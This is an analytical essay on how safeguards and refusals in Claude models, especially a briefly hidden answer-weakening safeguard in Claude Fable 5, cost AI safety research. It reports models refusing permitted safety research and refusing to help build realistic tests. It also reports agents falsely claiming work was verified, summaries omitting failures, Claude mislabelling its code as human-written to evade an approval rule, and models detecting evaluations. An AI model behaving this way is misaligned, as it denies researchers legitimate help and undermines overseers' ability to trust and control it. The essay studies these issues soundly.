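The argument is weaker for newer models, because they can also recognise the simulation itself. According to the institute's findings in the Opus 5 card, that model could tell real use from a simulated copy of the same tasks 95 percent of the time. The four older models scored between 72 and 88 percent on the same questions, which the institute had improved since the first study. The improvements raised every model's score.

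Reports from real work would avoid the problem, but they are few and they conflict. The institute's staff ran into refusals in their own research. Anthropic says none of its employees reported refusals as an obstacle to their work with Claude Code, beyond occasionally having to make minor changes to a prompt. They were using the same Claude models that refused most of the institute's safety research tasks. Anthropic's staff may have made less provocative requests, or reworded their requests without thinking the refusals worth reporting.

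More realistic tests would give a better answer, but models have also refused to help build them. Opus 4.6 declined to write software meant to make a safety test harder to recognise. In the institute's tests, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited ethical concerns about research with that aim.

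## What the errors cost safety research done with AI

Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with a safeguard that, unlike a refusal, researchers could not see. If a request seemed to be for help building the most advanced language models, Fable was meant to give a weaker answer without telling the user.

### Weaker answers without notice

In its launch announcement, Anthropic said users would see a notice whenever one of Fable's other new classifiers switched them to another model. It described the limits on AI development only in the system card. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's original statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

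Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by rewriting the request, adjusting the model's internal numbers as it worked, or adding a little extra training. The targeted requests included those about pipelines for training new models, systems that spread training over many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

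Anthropic worried that other developers would use Fable to build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, although it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a ban does little to stop developers willing to break it. Five days before the launch, Anthropic had published an essay arguing that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

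Anthropic hid the safeguard partly to reduce false positives. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) reproduces the company's explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release it quickly while wrongly flagging very few requests.

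The forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) accepts that hidden weakening is probably harder to get around, but asks why Anthropic didn't use it against cyberattacks, which seem more dangerous. One possible answer is that hidden weakening would mislead defenders. A company that asked Fable to check its code could get a deliberately incomplete list of flaws and conclude that its software was safe. AI researchers have the same problem when they rely on a model to check their work.

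The objections began within hours. Goldman reported that Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models, called the policy appalling, and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it supported the charge that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a non-profit research group, noted that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. His objection is central to the safety argument because holding back other developers reduces the danger only if Anthropic's own progress is safer than theirs.

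Late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic reversed the decision and apologised. Flagged requests have since gone visibly to a less capable model, first Opus 4.8 and now Opus 5. The current limits cover what Anthropic calls a narrow set of tasks, such as distributed training systems, chip design and low-level code for some unusual chips.

The notice had a drawback. Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. By September, Anthropic counted this classifier among those with its lowest false-positive rates, but it has not published the rate.

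### Why an unannounced weak answer is worse than a refusal

Suppose a researcher has Fable write the code for 100 small experiments on making a model less deceptive. If Fable refuses ten of them, the researcher has 90 sound results and a list of ten experiments to redo. If Fable instead writes weak versions of those ten without saying so, the researcher has 100 results and doesn't know which ten to distrust. If each experiment takes an hour to redo or check, redoing the ten refused ones takes 10 hours, while checking all 100 takes 100 hours.

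The check may not find the faults either. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from April 2026, describes a test with 11 safety research codebases that contained deliberate sabotage. The best AI auditor ranked a sabotaged codebase as more suspicious than a sound one only about 77 percent of the time. People with AI help did slightly worse. Fable's weakened answers might have been easier or harder to spot than this sabotage, because Anthropic meant to limit Fable's effectiveness, not to plant errors.

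Repeating an experiment doesn't help if the weakening affects one side of a comparison more than the other. Suppose a researcher compares a safety method that needs a large training run with one that only changes a model's instructions. The training run looks more like frontier development, so Fable might write poor code for it every time. The other method would then seem better even if it was worse.

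Secretly weakening a model could also make it look safer than it is. Some researchers measure how well models can do AI research, because a model that is very good at it could dangerously speed up AI development. A hidden limit on that ability would lower the model's score. Understanding AI reports that critics worried about academic benchmarking for similar reasons.

The claims above rest on argument rather than measurement. The hidden version was in use for only days, and a researcher whose results it had spoiled would have had no way of knowing. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that users also couldn't have reported false positives, as they had done to help Anthropic improve its earlier classifiers.

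The 0.03 percent estimate is less reassuring for AI researchers than for the average user. If the affected organisations sent 1 percent of all requests, Fable would have weakened about 3 percent of its answers to them. If they sent only 0.1 percent, that share would have been about 30 percent.

### Whether the limits covered safety research

Anthropic did not name safety research as a target, and most safety research has little to do with designing chips. Anthropic wrote in the revised system card that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research. But it announced no exemption for safety research, some of which involves training models.

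*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives the examples of safety training and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its author talked to many friends in safety research, almost none of whom could tell whether their work would trigger the hidden safeguard, so they were very reluctant to use Fable at all. This is an informal sample from the first day, but it suggests that researchers can lose time because of a hidden safeguard even on requests that don't trigger it.

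A reader replied to the post after the reversal with a case from the visible version. Fable had switched the reader to Opus 4.8 while they were trying to check and correct the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. That is hardly frontier development, so the switch looks like a false positive. The reader also thought the work was of high quality and would not have noticed the switch without the notice.

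Anthropic's own test of help with safety research is more systematic, but it counts only refusals, so it would have counted a deliberately weakened answer as help. Mythos 5 refused fewer of the test's short programming requests than any earlier model, and Fable 5 refused only slightly more than Mythos 5. These results probably come from the hidden version of the safeguard, because Anthropic's list of changes to the card after the reversal doesn't mention them.

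### Agents that stop partway

Now that the safeguard is visible, a person in a chat will notice when it acts. But when an agent works alone for hours, the researcher depends on the software and the agent's final report to find out whether the safeguard acted.

When a request to Fable through Anthropic's API is blocked, the response has the status code that normally means success, along with the reason the answer stopped. A program that has no fallback and doesn't check that reason could record the blocked step as finished, with an empty result.

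Blocking can distort safety research because the blocked material is unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose a researcher uses Fable to look for harmful behaviour in 1,000 conversations, 50 of which contain it. A classifier blocks 20 of the worst, and the researcher's program skips them. The researcher then finds harm in 30 of 980 conversations, or about 3 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent.

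The agent's report can be wrong too. In UK AISI's simulations, Claude models working alone often marked a safety research task as finished without attempting it. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final Mythos 5 by its own staff and found 16 in which Claude reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one case, it had to rebuild and run a revenue report, but it ran only preliminary checks and said it had verified the work "end-to-end". The revenue report failed as soon as the user tried it.

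In nine of the 886 uses, Claude tried to work around a block instead of stopping. One company rule required two people to approve code written by an AI agent. Claude tried to label its code as human-written, which would have reduced the requirement to one person, but a permission check stopped it.

These cases came from ordinary engineering at Anthropic, and none began with a safety refusal. They show that an agent can misreport unfinished work or evade a control, but not how often agents do so after a safeguard interrupts them. The counts are also rough, because Claude helped find the cases.

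Anthropic also asked models to summarize records of programming work that contained clear failures, such as failing tests. Earlier Claude models left out the failures more than half the time. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 left them out much less often, even though Anthropic had picked records in which the original model had misled the user.

The clearest measurement of what an interruption costs comes from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks. Safeguards interrupted 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 then took over for the rest of the task:

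| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 finishing interrupted attempts | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable lost about 70 percent of Mythos's lead over Opus. The safeguards interrupted only about a fifth of Fable's attempts, which Opus then took over. If Opus had matched its usual average on those attempts, Fable would have scored about 86.9 percent. Its actual score was lower, which may be because the interrupted tasks were harder for Opus or because half-finished work is difficult to take over. The difference is also small enough that chance could explain much of it. These were general programming tasks, so the figures are only a rough guide to safety research.

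### Automated alignment research

Interruptions matter more as agents do a larger share of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, power seeking and obeying disguised harmful requests.

Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, searched the web, chose a method and described it in a short paper. After a monitor checked its code for cheating, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It posted the result where the other agents could see it, then began again.

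For all ten problems, the best method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The improvement held when the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

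If agents choose the ideas and write the code, their refusals can determine which methods anyone tries. The separate scoring program would catch false claims of success, but it could not identify a promising method that every agent had avoided because it involved, say, training on examples of deception.

Small refusal rates also add up over a long project. An agent with a 1 percent chance of refusing at each step has about a 60 percent chance of completing 50 steps without a refusal, and about a 37 percent chance of completing 100. In practice, an agent can often try again after a refusal. Refusals also tend to cluster in certain subjects, so some projects would run smoothly while others stopped repeatedly.

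Each block is expensive compared with the agent's own work. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, not counting the hardware for training, and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Half an hour of a researcher's time spent sorting out a block costs as much as almost 19 hours of an agent's time.

However, the study is evidence of how much safety research could lose rather than of any actual loss. It also supports Anthropic's case for fallback, because the agents used Opus 4.8, the model that answered Fable's blocked requests at launch, and made progress on all ten problems despite any refusals they met.

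### Who gets the less restricted models

Before Mythos 5 was released, Anthropic's staff used it in their daily research, for instance to translate safety test prompts. Some outside evaluators also get versions without the usual training to avoid harm. At launch, most outside researchers had only Fable or an older model.

Verified access has since narrowed this gap for security staff and biologists, but Anthropic's guidance for Fable users mentions no similar programme for people who study AI. If the classifier blocks a university group's work on training systems, the group can report the block as a mistake or use Opus, but it has no obvious way to show that its purpose is safety.

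Unequal access makes some of Anthropic's results hard to check. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form. Anthropic reports scores of 84 to 93 percent for Mythos but none for Fable, because Fable's cybersecurity classifiers block that task. An outside researcher who has only Fable can't repeat the test. The outside evaluators provide some independent checking, but they too depend on Anthropic for access.

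The difference in access is documented, but nobody has measured how much it slows outside research. It may hardly matter for some projects. Chen and colleagues did their work through an Anthropic fellowship, but Opus 4.8 was available to the public, and many university groups could afford to run it at $4 an hour.

### Changes in what researchers study

Researchers might also start to avoid subjects that safeguards block, or switch to open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert's account of the launch in Interconnects, predicts a similar move. Lambert could not trust Fable for research on building models and wrote that the episode had made colleagues more determined to build open ones. Hugging Face had a more immediate reason to switch, because commercial safeguards blocked its investigation.

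These examples show why researchers might switch, but not how many have. A rise in papers about open-weight models would not prove that many had switched, because researchers often need such models for other reasons. For example, Chen and colleagues trained only open-weight models because their methods change a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

Moving to open-weight models would have some benefits. Anyone can repeat an experiment on an open-weight model, and no provider can quietly change the model between runs. But researchers might learn less about the most capable closed models, which may behave differently.

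Refusals could do more harm if they lead researchers to change subjects. In UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 refused safety research more often than the same tasks with ordinary aims. If models help more readily to improve another model's mathematics than to reduce its self-preservation, a researcher short of time has a reason to choose mathematics. AI would then speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, even if each refusal delayed a researcher by only a few minutes. This is plausible, but no direct evidence shows that researchers have changed subjects for this reason.

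### The case for accepting the costs

The safeguards did not affect most sessions even at Fable's launch, and Anthropic has since narrowed several of the classifiers. Models have also become more likely to help with safety research.

When a block occurs, the user usually still gets an answer from a weaker model, and loses more on harder work. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.8 was only about five points behind Mythos 5. On the hardest tasks in FrontierCode, another programming test, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 percent and Fable 29.3 percent. A researcher who needs routine code would hardly notice the switch, but one with a problem at the limit of what models can do might lose most of the benefit of the better model.

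The limits on frontier development might help safety research overall. They target large training systems and chip design, which most safety researchers don't need. If the limits delay other developers more than they delay safety work, researchers gain time to prepare for more dangerous models. But for that to happen, the limits have to slow well-funded developers, who can write the code themselves or use another company's model.

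The main argument for caution is the size of the possible harm. If the blocks took ten hours a year from each of 10,000 safety researchers, at $150 an hour, they would cost $15 million a year. Safeguards that lowered the yearly probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by at least 15 in a million would be worth that cost.

This calculation counts lost research only as lost wages. The research is also meant to prevent catastrophes, so delaying it could make them more likely. If the delay added 20 in a million to the yearly risk and the safeguards removed only 15, the safeguards would do more harm than good even if the researchers' time were free. The risk of a catastrophe therefore doesn't justify the safeguards by itself, because they could raise that risk as well as lower it.

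### What would have to be counted

Comparing the two costs would take figures that nobody has published:

| What to count | Who could count it |
|---|---|
| Blocks, fallbacks and partial refusals in real safety research, by subject | Developers, if researchers identify their work |
| Steps that agents skipped, and how many of these the researchers noticed | Researchers who check their agents' logs |
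| Time lost and errors added by a fallback | Anyone who can run the same tasks with and without safeguards |
| Projects that researchers dropped or moved to other models | Surveys of research groups |
| Harmful requests that safeguards stopped and attackers could not get answered elsewhere | Developers and governments |

Anthropic is well placed to supply some of these figures. It keeps requests to its Fable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives, and it can compare Fable with Mythos to isolate the effect of the safeguards, as it did on Terminal-Bench. Outside researchers would still have to identify which requests were safety research, because a classifier that blocks such requests by mistake can't reliably recognize them.

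The benefits of blocking requests are harder to count than the costs, because a blocked request doesn't show that an attack would have followed. Converting figures for either the costs or the benefits into a change in the chance of a catastrophe would also take a lot of guesswork.

Some of the costs would not appear in any developer's records, because a researcher who expects a block may never send the request. The safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable in its first days would have looked the same in Anthropic's data as people who had no need of it.
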